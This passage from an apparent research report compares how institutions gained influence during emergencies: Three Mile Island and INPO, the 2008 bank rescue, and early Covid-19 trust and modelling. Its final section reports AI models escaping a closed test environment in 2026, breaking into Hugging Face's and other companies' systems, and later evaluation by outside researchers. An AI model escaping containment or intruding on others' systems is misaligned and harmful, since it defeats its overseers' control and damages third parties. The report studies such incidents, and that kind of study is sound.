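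Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but according to CSIS, a review by senior executives left it with more authority. INPO therefore gained much of its influence after the emergency was over. The NRC also helped, perhaps unintentionally. In 1987 it ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. A private body's criticism is harder to ignore when a regulator has already closed the plant, which matters for any proposal that AI companies police themselves.

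American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, Claims Journal reports. Camacho notes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (E&E News) that the country has had no nuclear accident since 1979. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period and utilities had a financial reason to keep their reactors running. But researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, according to E&E News.

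Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, but Camacho reports that several reactor startups are reluctant to join. They have no operating plants to lose if another company has an accident, so the threat that led the older companies to cooperate matters less to them.

### The four questions

1. Before the accident, officials relied on Metropolitan Edison for information about its own plant, as Scranton's first announcement shows. How far residents trusted it is less clear. All the surveys that Dohrenwend and colleagues combined began after the accident, so they give no earlier level of trust to compare with.
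2. Denton gained the most during the emergency. He was a newcomer to the public but a senior official of an established agency, so his case supports the claim about established organisations only in part. The company's collapse counts against it. INPO did not yet exist, though the utilities that created it were as established as any in the industry.
3. Denton's influence cost almost nothing in direct spending. Power Magazine, quoting his Washington Post obituary, puts his salary at $50,000 a year. His influence depended on a federal post, a president's endorsement, a staff of specialists and being at the plant, and of these a philanthropic funder could have paid only for expertise. INPO depended on the utilities' money and their chief executives' time.
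4. Denton's role as national spokesman ended with the emergency. In February 1980, when Budnitz addressed the survey results to him, he was running the same NRC office as before. INPO's influence has lasted for more than four decades, sustained by inspections, insurance and the fear of another accident.

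## The United States bank rescue, 2008

In the autumn of 2008, the United States Treasury gained control of up to $700 billion to stabilise the financial system, 15 days after its first request to congressional leaders. The Treasury already had a plan, but it had no legal power to carry it out, and many lawmakers distrusted the department. At Three Mile Island, it is hard to tell how much of Denton's rise was due to his official post and how much to his apparent honesty. The bank rescue makes it easier to separate the effects of trust in an organisation, its legal position and having a plan ready.

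### The "break the glass" memorandum

American banks held large amounts of securities backed by home loans, which lost value from 2007 as more borrowers defaulted. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend, and the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, financed its sale to a competitor. Two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, then wrote a memorandum on what to do if things got worse, which they called the "break the glass" plan. *Break the Glass* (McCormick, 2023) quotes the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, who compared the plan to a fire alarm enclosed in glass.

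Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, his own account of the period, lists four options:

- Buy the mortgage securities that banks could not sell.
- Insure those securities against losses.
- Buy shares in the banks themselves.
- Refinance risky home loans into loans with a government guarantee, so that fewer borrowers would default.

The two officials had in mind a fund of $500 billion. They revised the memo more than a dozen times in discussions with colleagues and the Fed, but it still ran to only ten pages. Kashkari described it as "No details just concepts" in Marketplace's interview *The man in charge of TARP* (2018). The officials did anticipate some complaints. According to Sorkin, who obtained a copy of the memo while reporting for his book *Too Big to Fail*, they warned that buying securities would do nothing for homeowners without a further programme, and would not guarantee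 that banks resumed lending.

In April, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson showed the plan to Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke. Both thought it reasonable, but they shelved it because every option needed approval from Congress, which was unlikely to give it while the economy was still growing. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), an account by three people who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, gives another reason: a refusal by Congress might itself set off the collapse.

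Swagel saw that Congress would act only when Paulson and Bernanke could say that the crisis had arrived, and that by then it might be too late to stop it. But the economist René Stulz, in a comment published with Swagel's paper, argues that officials had had ample warning since August 2007, and that after Bear Stearns they should have worked out how to handle a run on an investment bank.

### From Lehman's failure to the three-page request

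The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The next day the Fed rescued the insurer AIG with an emergency loan. In the same week, a large money market fund announced losses on Lehman's debt. Savers treat these funds much like bank accounts. Investors pulled about $200 billion out of them between 5 and 19 September. The funds normally make short-term loans to big companies, and some of those companies told the Treasury that they might be unable to pay their staff.

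The law limited what the Fed and the Treasury could do. The Fed could lend against good collateral but could not give a bank new capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Treasury had no authority to save Lehman. According to Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, the head of the Kansas City Fed told colleagues on 16 September that they tended to react "ad hoc" and needed an intervention programme. The New York Fed's lawyers had also compiled the *Doomsday Book* (2006), a collection of emergency documents and memoranda. Such papers are most useful to an institution that already has the powers it needs, and the Treasury did not have them.

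On the evening of 18 September, Paulson and Bernanke met the leaders of both parties in Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Suddenly, those bailout buckets looked too small* reports that Bernanke warned them they were talking about "a matter of days". Senator Charles Schumer recalled that listeners "gulped". The Democrats present still asked for limits on executives' pay and a share of any profits for taxpayers. The leaders had little means of checking the two men's judgement of the danger and largely accepted it, but they bargained over the remedy.

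Two days later the Treasury sent Congress a draft law three pages long. The draft, *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008), would have let the Treasury secretary buy mortgage-related assets for two years on whatever terms he chose, and hold up to $700 billion of them at any one time. Section 8 stated that his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". The $700 billion was equal to about 5% of the country's yearly output, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab*.

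Kashkari agreed with his interviewer that the Treasury had more or less made up the amount it requested. Officials had repeatedly underestimated the crisis and expected only one chance to ask, so they wanted as much as Paulson thought Congress would accept. Swagel insists that the draft was a starting point for negotiation but calls its brevity a communications mistake.

### Two votes in the House

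Negotiators reached a deal with the leaders of both parties late on Saturday 27 September. By then the draft had grown to 106 pages, as Time reported. The conditions that Congress added to the Treasury's request included:

- **Instalments.** Congress released only the first $350 billion and kept a say over the rest.
- **Oversight.** The law created a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel, and gave the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, a role as well. Treasury staff soon joked that more people would oversee the programme than run it.
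- **Pay.** Firms that took the money had to accept fairly modest limits on what they paid their executives.
- **Warrants.** Firms selling assets had to give the government rights to buy their shares at a set price, so that taxpayers would gain if the firms recovered.

On Monday 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205. It would have passed if twelve opponents had voted the other way. The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8% that day, which wiped out more than $1 trillion in share value. Kashkari recalls members of Congress saying that calls from the public had run 99 to one against the bill, and that after the fall they were closer to 50–50.

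The House approved an amended bill on Friday 3 October by 263 votes to 171, with 57 fewer members voting against it than on the Monday. ProPublica's *House Vote 681* shows that Democrats supported it by 172 to 63, while Republicans, the president's party, still opposed it by 108 to 91.

The fall in share prices is a better explanation for the change than a sudden increase in deference to Paulson and Bernanke, which is unconvincing because they had warned of disaster before both votes. The fall was public, so it was much closer to Yudkowsky's fire alarm than a private briefing in the Capitol was. The amendments may also have won some votes.

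Raising the alarm also caused problems. Paulson and Bernanke had to frighten Congress while reassuring investors, and Kashkari says this muddled their message. Swagel believes that their public warnings, followed by Congress's visible struggle to respond, helped scare households and firms into cutting their spending, though he leaves open how large this effect was.

### The switch to buying bank shares

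The Treasury had asked for money to buy mortgage securities, but within two weeks of the law's passage it decided to buy shares in banks instead. Suppose a bank values a security at $60. If the Treasury pays $60 for it, the bank has cash in place of a doubtful asset but no additional capital. If the Treasury pays $70, the bank gains $10 of capital. If the Treasury spends $60 on new shares in the bank, the bank's capital rises by $60.

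Jester and colleagues estimate that each dollar of capital invested also supports $8 to $12 of lending, so $250 billion of new capital could support $2–3 trillion. Buying securities would also have been slow, because there were more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities to price. Treasury staff expected to hold only a small trial auction by December.

A clause in the final law allowed the Treasury to change course. Besides mortgage assets, the secretary could buy "any other financial instrument" he judged necessary for financial stability, after consulting the Fed's chairman. Between 9 and 13 October, officials completed the terms for a share purchase programme. On the 13th, Paulson and Bernanke presented them to the heads of the nine largest American banks, who accepted. The Treasury set aside $250 billion for the programme and had invested $194.2 billion in 317 institutions by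 late January.

The Treasury had no power to force a healthy bank to sell it shares, so it offered terms that a sensible bank would accept. The shares carried no vote in ordinary matters and paid a dividend of 5% for the first five years and 9% afterwards. Critics said that the Treasury had overpaid. Swagel accepts that the investor Warren Buffett got a better deal from Goldman Sachs, but argues that the generous terms brought in many banks quickly.

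Swagel denies that the original request was a trick. He writes that Paulson disliked government ownership of banks and meant to buy securities, and that a proposal to buy bank shares would have won no Republican votes in the House. Jester and colleagues agree about Paulson's original intention, but report that he changed his mind earlier than Swagel suggests. While Congress was still negotiating, they and Bernanke told Paulson that the banks would probably need capital. Paulson agreed and told President George W. Bush so. Some members of Congress may therefore have voted for a plan to buy securities when the Treasury already expected to put capital into the banks.

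### Trust in the Treasury and the Fed

Calls to Congress are a poor measure of public opinion because angry people are more likely to call. In a Pew Research Center poll from 19–22 September 2008, 57% of Americans said the government was doing the right thing in potentially investing billions to keep financial institutions and markets secure, while 30% said it was doing the wrong thing. The question was worded favourably, and it measured support for a policy more than confidence in the Treasury.

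Swagel writes that by early November public opinion had begun to turn, and officials seriously doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money. Paulson had run Goldman Sachs, and many people assumed that he was looking after Wall Street. The change of plan made things worse, and Swagel and his colleagues concluded that they could not again ask for money for one purpose and spend it on another.

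The Fed also gained power in the emergency without gaining lasting public trust. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who rated its work as excellent or good fell from 53% in 2003 to 30% in July 2009. The polls were six years apart, so the rescue cannot account for all of the fall, but if the claim about alarms were right, one would expect a rise. The fall fits Albertson and Gadarian's finding that anxious people turn against those they blame for a danger, since the Fed had been supervising banks for years before the crisis.

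An official's position mattered more than his reputation in dealings with lawmakers. Kashkari, who was 35 when he took charge of the programme, found that members of Congress deferred much more to the Treasury secretary and the Fed chairman than to him. He thought party leaders supported the officials but ordinary members did not.

### Policy windows and the ideas "lying around"

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of why governments suddenly adopt proposals they have long ignored. He describes three largely independent processes: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes. When all three line up, a policy window opens, a short period in which a proposal that had no chance before can succeed. Advocates who have kept a proposal ready can then present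 it as a solution to the current problem.

The 2008 rescue broadly fits this pattern well. The options hardly changed between April and September, while the problem became impossible to ignore and party leaders became willing to act. The window was also short, if officials were right in November to doubt that Congress would approve more money.

Kingdon's account is less useful for prediction. If the House had rejected the bill a second time, someone using it could just as easily have said that the political mood was not yet right. The first vote also shows that a good proposal and an urgent problem may not be enough to pass a bill, even with the support of both parties' leaders.

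The economist Milton Friedman wrote in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas that are "lying around". He thought economists should therefore keep alternatives available until they become politically possible.

The Treasury chose from ideas that were already available, but there were far more of them than it could use. Academic economists were calling for the government to buy bank shares. One of them, Luigi Zingales, proposed compelling banks' creditors to exchange their loans for shares. This would have required a change in bankruptcy law, and the last major change had taken years of debate. Swagel suggests that anyone who wants the government to "force" banks to do something should name the section of the legal code that allows it. Friedman's remark therefore applies only to ideas that an institution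 can lawfully carry out or that lawmakers will approve in a few days.

Outsiders still had some influence. The memo grew out of repeated suggestions from people in the financial industry that the Treasury buy the banks' bad assets. When the Treasury later switched to buying shares, the academics' arguments for doing so gave it support.

### What the prepared plan was worth

The memo probably helped mainly by getting Treasury and Fed officials to discuss the same short list of options in advance. After Lehman failed, they could start from that list, and its third option became the core of the rescue. But the memo did not contain the terms of the share purchases, a reliable cost estimate or a plan for running the programme. Kashkari had guessed that he would need about a dozen staff, and six months later he had 140. In April 2009, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking what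 the Treasury's strategy was.

A more detailed plan might not have helped. The Treasury spent weeks designing auctions for mortgage securities, with much help from academic experts. The auctions were nearly ready by late October, when Paulson cancelled them to keep money in reserve for banks and other firms that might still fail. Cook and Corlouer suggest that organisations can spend well during an alarm by carrying out plans they refined beforehand. In 2008, however, a rough list of several options proved more useful than a refined version of one, because nobody knew how the crisis would develop.

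The memo may not have been essential. Buying bad assets and buying bank shares were both familiar ideas, and Sweden had dealt with a banking crisis in the early 1990s. Officials might have produced the same list in a few days without the memo, although they had little time.

### The four questions

1. Before the alarm, the Democratic leaders of Congress distrusted the Bush White House, according to Swagel. They still listened when Paulson and Bernanke warned of a collapse. This may reflect the two men's offices and access to information as much as their reputations.
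2. The Treasury's influence grew most. The Fed's grew too, since it used its own balance sheet to extend the rescue beyond $700 billion. Both were already powerful, as the claim about established organisations predicts, but the Treasury's gain came through a law that lawmakers first rejected and then passed with conditions.
3. The $700 billion was not the price of this influence, because it was the money over which the Treasury gained control. The direct cost was a few officials' time. The Treasury also paid in concessions to Congress, and it depended on its legal position and on a visible fall in the markets. A philanthropic funder could pay for a memo like Swagel and Kashkari's, or for outside experts to advise on one, but would then need an official with the standing to present it.
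4. Political support weakened within about a month, but the legal authority lasted longer. In February 2009 President Barack Obama told Congress that he was "infuriated" by how the previous administration had handled the help for banks. He nevertheless kept the Treasury office that ran it almost unchanged.

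## The first months of Covid-19, 2020

When Covid-19 reached Western Europe in early 2020, trust in governments rose within weeks, then later fell back in most places where researchers kept measuring it. These changes are better documented than those at Three Mile Island or during the bank rescue, because several research teams had surveyed people before the danger became obvious. The pandemic also shows how an organisation outside government can shape official decisions. Epidemic modellers at Imperial College London had advised the British government for almost two decades, and in March 2020 their projections became known around the world.

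### The rally effect and the benchmark of 2001

A rally effect is a rise in public support for leaders or institutions at the start of a crisis. The political scientist John Mueller introduced the phrase "rally round the flag" in 1970, in research on the popularity of American presidents since 1945. He applied it to international events that directly involve a national leader and are "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused", which would exclude a long recession, however harmful.

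The largest rally on record followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon* (Baum, 2002) reports that approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% to 86% within about a week. Franklin Roosevelt had gained only 12 points after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Trust in the federal government rose too. In July 2000, 42% of Americans said they could trust Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. By October 2001 the figure was 60%, the highest since 1968, according to Gallup's *Trust in Government Increases Sharply In Wake of Terrorist Attacks*. Gallup cautioned that people might be thinking of the response to the September 11 attacks rather than government in general. The Brookings Institution (2002) asked a similar question and found 57% shortly after the attacks but only 40% the following May, still above its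 pre-attack figure. Gross, Brewer and Aday (2009), in *Confidence in Government and Emotional Responses to Terrorism After September 11, 2001*, also found a significant fall between autumn 2001 and summer 2002. They interviewed the same people both times, so differences between samples don't explain the decline.

Scholars disagree about why rallies happen. Some point to patriotism, while others note that opposition politicians tend to go quiet at first and that journalists depend on the government for information. Baum adds that most of a president's own supporters already approve of him, so new support must come mainly from the opposition and independents. Similarly, if nearly every minister already relies on a trusted organisation's advice, an alarm cannot win over many more.

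### What researchers measured in spring 2020

*The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) uses an online survey of about 1,000 adults in each of 15 Western European countries, conducted from 2 March to 3 April. The survey happened to be running when seven of the countries began a national lockdown. The polling company sent out invitations in batches, so whether someone answered before or after the lockdown started was more or less random. Those who answered afterwards trusted their government slightly more and were about 4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the party of the prime minister or president. They did not differ from earlier respondents in their position on the left–right scale.

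Two studies of the Netherlands reached different conclusions about why trust in government rose. *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science* attributes the rise to the lockdown, while Schraff (2020), *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, attributes it to the spread of the virus. A third Dutch study, Hegewald and Schraff (2022), *Who rallies around the flag?*, has an especially clean baseline because its participants first answered in December 2019 and January 2020.

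Sweden is a useful comparison because its government relied mainly on voluntary cooperation and never ordered people to stay at home. Researchers there questioned the same people in late February or early March and again about a month later.

| Place | Whom the researchers compared | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries with lockdowns | Different people, just before and just after the lockdown | Government: 2.4–3.2% of the full scale |
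| Netherlands, *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science* | The public before and after the measures of mid-March | Government: 18%; science: 6% |
| Netherlands, Hegewald and Schraff | The same 1,832 people, before the pandemic and in March | Parliament: about 1 point on an 11-point scale among the least trusting |
| Sweden, no lockdown | The same 7,206 people, about a month apart | Government authorities: 10% of the full scale |

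The studies used different questions and scales, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The Swedish rise probably looks larger than the rise in the seven countries because it covers the whole period in which the pandemic became serious, whereas Bol and colleagues tried to isolate what changed at the moment of lockdown, when many people were already alarmed. Most of the Swedish participants were volunteers, but trust rose just as much in a smaller sample chosen to resemble the population. Trust in that sample was also higher than in December 2018, by about 9% of the scale.

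### Policy or fear

Bol and colleagues argue that citizens saw that a lockdown was necessary and rewarded the governments that imposed one. If fear of the virus had caused the rise in trust, they reason, trust should have risen with the number of deaths, and it did not. Closing schools or workplaces had no measurable effect on trust.

Schraff objects that trust was already rising before the Dutch lockdown, and at a changing pace. Suppose an index of trust stands at 50, 51, 54 and 60 at the end of four successive weeks, and a lockdown starts after the third. People interviewed in the fourth week will be more trusting than those interviewed earlier, even if the lockdown had no effect. Subtracting a steady weekly increase does not solve the problem, because the increases were getting larger, and the excess looks like an effect of the lockdown. When Schraff allowed for a curve of this kind in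 the Dutch data, the lockdown effect disappeared, while the effect of rising infections remained.

Bol and colleagues had allowed for a straight-line trend but not a curved one. They also repeated their analysis 1,000 times with lockdown dates chosen at random and almost always found no effect. This makes Schraff's objection less worrying for their results but does not remove it, because governments tended to impose lockdowns when infections were growing fastest.

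The Swedish result counts against the view that strict measures were needed to raise trust. So does a finding, cited by Hegewald and Schraff, that support for governments was already increasing when the first lockdowns began in other countries. They also cite a Swiss study in which fear was associated with more trust in political institutions, and anger with less. On balance, the sense of threat seems to explain much of the rise in trust.

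The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because a lockdown is itself an alarm. People who had dismissed the news from Italy could not overlook an order to stay at home, and they knew their neighbours had received it too. A lockdown may therefore have raised trust both by frightening people and by showing them that the government was acting.

What an institution must do to gain influence depends on which explanation is right. If fear alone raises trust, whoever is in office gains it without having to do anything. If people reward decisions, an institution has to make one, and only a government can order a lockdown. Neither explanation gives a charity much reason to expect the same gain.

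### Who rallied, and who did not

Hegewald and Schraff found that trust in parliament rose most among the people who had trusted it least before the pandemic. It did not rise among those who had started above about 6 out of 10. Trust rose sharply among people aged 55 and over, who were in more danger from the virus, and stayed flat among those aged 30 or under.

Some of the catching up may be a statistical illusion, because a person who gives an unusually low answer one month will often give a more typical one the next, even if nothing has happened. But trust also rose more among people with low incomes and voters for populist parties, groups the researchers did not select by their earlier answers about trust.

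If existing trust simply produced more trust, one would expect a different pattern. But Cook and Corlouer's feedback exponent describes organisations, not members of the public. An institution could gain trust mainly from its former critics and still gain more than its rivals. The Dutch study can't test that, because it followed trust in only one institution.

*When Distrust Goes Viral*, by contrast, reports that thinking about the pandemic lowered trust in politicians, the media and the European Union, mainly because of worries about money. It also raised support for scientific expertise. These findings come from a large online experiment in Europe in June 2020, in which researchers asked some participants about Covid-19 before asking about institutions and others only afterwards. The pattern resembles the laboratory results on anxiety, in which medical bodies gained trust and the president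 did not. The experiment took place three months after the first lockdowns, when many people had lost income, so it does not contradict a rise in trust in March. But not every epidemic produces a rally. During the swine flu epidemic of 2009, trust in Dutch institutions fell at the peak of the crisis.

### How long the rise lasted

In Sweden, confidence in the officials and politicians who commented on the virus rose at first but soon returned to its earlier level (Medical Xpress, 2021). In Germany the rise lasted longer. According to the University of Oldenburg, trust in political institutions surged in the first year of the pandemic and then declined considerably. Trust in the police and the print media also fell, and did not return to its pre-pandemic level until spring 2023. Schulz (2025), in *Political trust formation during the COVID-19 pandemic in Germany*, surveyed Germans three times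 over a year and found that political trust dropped sharply after the second survey.

In England, more infections did not always bring more trust in the government. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* began after the first wave, so it missed any early rise in trust. Trust was lowest around New Year 2021, when cases were at their highest and 27.7% of people had at least a fair amount of trust. It was highest that March, at 44.0%, when cases were low and restrictions were starting to ease. By then, people had most of a year of decisions to judge the government by. Fear may increase trust in an institution at the start of an emergency, but people seem to judge the institution more by its results as the emergency goes on.

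Cook and Corlouer assume that influence does not fade during the alarm phase. That might hold for an emergency lasting a few weeks, but it looks optimistic for one lasting half a year, at least for influence that rests on public trust.

### Imperial College's modellers before the pandemic

An outside organisation's influence depends more on a few officials than on the general public. Imperial's modellers had been building relationships with such officials for years.

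The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson set up the group's research centre in 2007 with money from the college and the Medical Research Council, a public funder. He describes its history in a statement to Britain's official inquiry into the pandemic response, Ferguson (2023), *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*. The centre grew from about 50 people to more than 150 by 2020. It became a collaborating centre of the World Health Organization in 2008 and won a grant in 2014 to run a joint research unit with Public Health England, the government's public health agency. Some staff held posts at both.

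Ferguson had advised the government during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises ministers in a crisis, and he sat on it for every infectious disease emergency that followed: swine flu, Ebola, Zika and Covid-19. He also belonged to the group of modellers that reported to SAGE. When his team began work on the new virus on 13 January 2020, the officials responsible already knew him.

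Five people at Imperial produced the first estimate of the size of the outbreak in Wuhan, and by mid-March about 80 staff and students were contributing. An organisation founded that January could hardly have hired 80 trained epidemiologists in two months at any price, but Imperial already had them working on malaria, HIV and other diseases.

This is the clearest case so far of influence that a philanthropist helped to pay for. The council's grant made up less than a tenth of the centre's research funding. Other major funders included the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and Community Jameel, a philanthropy that gave a large donation for a related institute in 2019. Most of that donation paid for a building, and most of the centre's research concerned poorer countries. The funders were paying for research, and the centre's influence in Whitehall was largely a by-product.

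### Access without agreement

Ferguson says he had no meetings or discussions with government ministers during the pandemic. His advice reached them through civil servants and the two scientists who led SAGE, Chris Whitty (the chief medical officer for England) and Patrick Vallance (the government's chief scientific adviser).

The advisers were discussing two broad strategies. Mitigation means slowing an epidemic to lower its peak, while accepting that a large part of the population will be infected. Suppression means cutting contacts until each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so that the epidemic shrinks. Mitigation was the working assumption in official discussions until mid-March. Imperial presented some stricter scenarios on 25 February, but Whitty immediately responded that they might push the epidemic into the winter, when hospitals are under more strain.

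On 3 March, SAGE considered models from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, which had worked independently and reached similar results. The strategy stayed the same, although a summary paper for the same meeting concluded that in the reasonable worst case, demand for hospital beds would "still greatly exceed supply" whatever the planned measures achieved.

Ferguson came to feel that officials were treating the projections as unlikely to come true. At the SAGE meeting on 10 March he asked the Number 10 officials whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. Later that day he emailed Ben Warner, one of the prime minister's advisers, a paper on when to bring in restrictions. He was extremely keen for the prime minister to see it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023*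 (2023).

In the email, Ferguson warned that shutting down society "could be worse than the disease", and that nobody knew whether a country could stay shut down until a vaccine arrived. He did not demand a lockdown, but he thought the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation, decide later that the deaths were unacceptable and have to change course in the middle of a national crisis.

Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley argued openly for suppression in a paper that the modelling group considered on 11 March. He estimated that mitigation could lead to between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson thought some of the paper's assumptions were hard to defend. He also believed that scientists have no more right than other citizens to decide policy, and that governments find it hard to trust advisers who campaign. He writes that he did not strongly advise a switch to suppression before 13 March.

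Cook and Corlouer suggest that during an alarm, organisations can take reputational risks that they would have avoided earlier. Ferguson was slow to take such a risk even when he expected hundreds of thousands of deaths. His restraint may have been one reason officials had kept inviting him for 19 years. A funder who pays for such access should not assume that the people who have it will use it to press for a particular policy.

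### Report 9

On 16 March, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020) published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, which most people called Report 9. It projected that if nobody did anything to slow the virus, about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. Critical care beds in Great Britain could run out as early as the second week of April.

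More important for policy, the report found that mitigation would only halve the number of deaths and would still leave intensive care units with many times more patients than they could treat. It concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy at that point, although restrictions might have to continue, on and off, until a vaccine was available.

Simple arithmetic gives roughly the headline figure. If four in five of Great Britain's roughly 65 million people catch a virus that kills 1% of those infected, about 520,000 die. SAGE had been using a fatality rate of 1% as its reasonable worst case since the start of March, so any of its members could have done the sum. The model was needed to compare strategies and to show when hospitals would fill up. The figure probably made headlines around the world partly because of who had published it.

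### How far the report changed policy

On the day the report came out, the British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact. It imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March, as Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* recounts. In the United States, the White House asked people on 16 March to avoid gatherings of more than ten. When President Donald Trump extended the guidelines at the end of the month, he cited the figure of 2.2 million deaths.

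This sequence led many people to credit or blame Report 9 for the lockdowns. Its publication on 16 March can't have caused the decision announced that day, but officials had already seen the results. In its introduction to the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's paper, the government states that the modelling had informed policy "in recent weeks". Ferguson also writes that government planning seemed to speed up after 13 March, three days before publication.

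Other countries did not need the report either. Of the seven that Bol and colleagues studied, Italy and Spain were already in lockdown when it appeared, and Austria's lockdown began that day. The British government could see those countries' hospitals on television and had similar projections from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, so it might well have made the same decision without Imperial's group.

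The modelling probably helped to convince British officials over several weeks, together with the news from Italy and better data on how far the virus had spread in Britain. Publication then gave governments a simple way to explain a decision that was already under way. If so, Imperial influenced the timing of the decision more than the choice itself.

Timing could still matter a great deal. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the response of the country's four governments "too little, too late" and concludes that lockdown became inevitable only because of what they had done and failed to do. The inquiry estimates that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000. If that is roughly right, an adviser who could bring the decision forward by a week would have achieved more than one who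 had doubled their influence by April.

The estimate is disputed. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that it came from modelling by Ferguson's own team, and that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson criticised the inquiry for treating speculative modelling as historical fact. The estimate is not independent evidence of how much Imperial's advice was worth, but it does show that officials were still relying on the group's models more than five years after Report 9.

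### The agency that lost trust

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) entered the pandemic with advantages that Imperial lacked. It was the United States government's public health agency, with a famous name, a large budget and official responsibility for responding to outbreaks. In Albertson and Gadarian's smallpox experiment, it had gained more trust than any other body.

In the real pandemic, Americans' trust in the CDC fell. In polls by the health research organisation KFF, 83% said in April 2020 that they trusted the agency at least a fair amount to provide reliable information about the coronavirus. By September the figure was 67%. Among Republicans it had dropped from 90% to 60%, a much steeper fall than among Democrats. KFF's more recent figure of fewer than half comes from a different question, about the agency's core duties, so although trust clearly declined, the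 full extent is uncertain.

In April, Republicans trusted the CDC at least as much as other Americans did, so the split between the parties developed during the emergency. The CDC had made mistakes. Its first test kits were faulty, and in April it reversed its advice on masks. The president also publicly contradicted its experts. Rallies in public support tend to be larger when the opposition keeps quiet, but here the criticism came from the head of the agency's own government.

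Newcomers meanwhile found large audiences. In March 2020, journalists at The Atlantic and volunteers started the COVID Tracking Project, which collected each state's figures on tests, cases and deaths because the federal government was not publishing a complete national count. News organisations and government bodies came to rely on it. Also in March, Tomas Pueyo, a technology executive with no background in epidemiology, wrote an online essay that called for immediate restrictions and drew tens of millions of views.

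It is hard to say what Pueyo's readers did differently, so the size of his audience is weak evidence that he influenced decisions. The tracking project is a stronger counterexample to the claim about established organisations. It started with no reputation, but it supplied data that people urgently needed and the responsible agency had failed to provide. Its volunteers stopped collecting data after a year, when federal reporting had improved.

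### The four questions

1. Before the alarm, trust in government varied widely between countries and between groups within them. The CDC had high trust in both American parties. Imperial's modellers had the confidence of British health officials, but few members of the public had heard of them.
2. Governments gained public trust as well as emergency powers. Imperial gained a worldwide audience and probably some influence over the timing of British policy. Both had influence already, as the claim predicts. The CDC's decline and the success of the COVID Tracking Project count against it.
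3. Governments paid nothing for the initial rise in trust, which depended on being in office when people became frightened. Imperial's influence depended on 13 years of funding for its centre, on staff it could move to the new problem and on seats that officials had given it. A philanthropic funder could have paid for the first two, and some did, but had no way to buy the seats.
4. Public trust in governments faded, within months in Sweden and after about a year in Germany. The CDC's early trust reversed. Imperial's influence lasted longer, though there is little sign that it compounded. Ferguson left SAGE in May 2020 after a newspaper reported that he had broken lockdown rules, but he continued to sit on other advisory groups, and his team went on to model vaccination and the end of restrictions in 2021. Its direct contacts with government departments narrowed over time, because officials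 increasingly sent requests through the secretariat of the modelling group, so that the whole government would work from consistent figures.

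## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing, including one it had not yet released, had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

Eight days later, three outside researchers were working in OpenAI's offices. Two came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. METR was not part of government, unlike Harold Denton at Three Mile Island or the Treasury in 2008. Philanthropists can fund organisations like METR, so what it gained from the incident tests Cook and Corlouer's claim more directly than the earlier cases do.

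### From the disclosure to the call to slow down

Other companies soon reported similar events, and by September some of their leaders were asking for slower progress. The September dates up to the 18th come from a timeline in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026).

- **Late July and August.** Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its own tests and disclosed three break-ins that nobody had noticed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August, according to Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.
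- **26 August.** OpenAI published its own account, which called the episode a "warning shot". METR published the outside researchers' report on the same day.
- **8 September.** A researcher resigned from Anthropic over the industry's attitude to safety and its record. Many other researchers publicly echoed these concerns.
- **12–13 September.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to slow the pace at which they improve AI. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call.
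- **16 September.** OpenAI announced that it had found further safety breaches by its models.
- **18 September.** Google announced that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May.
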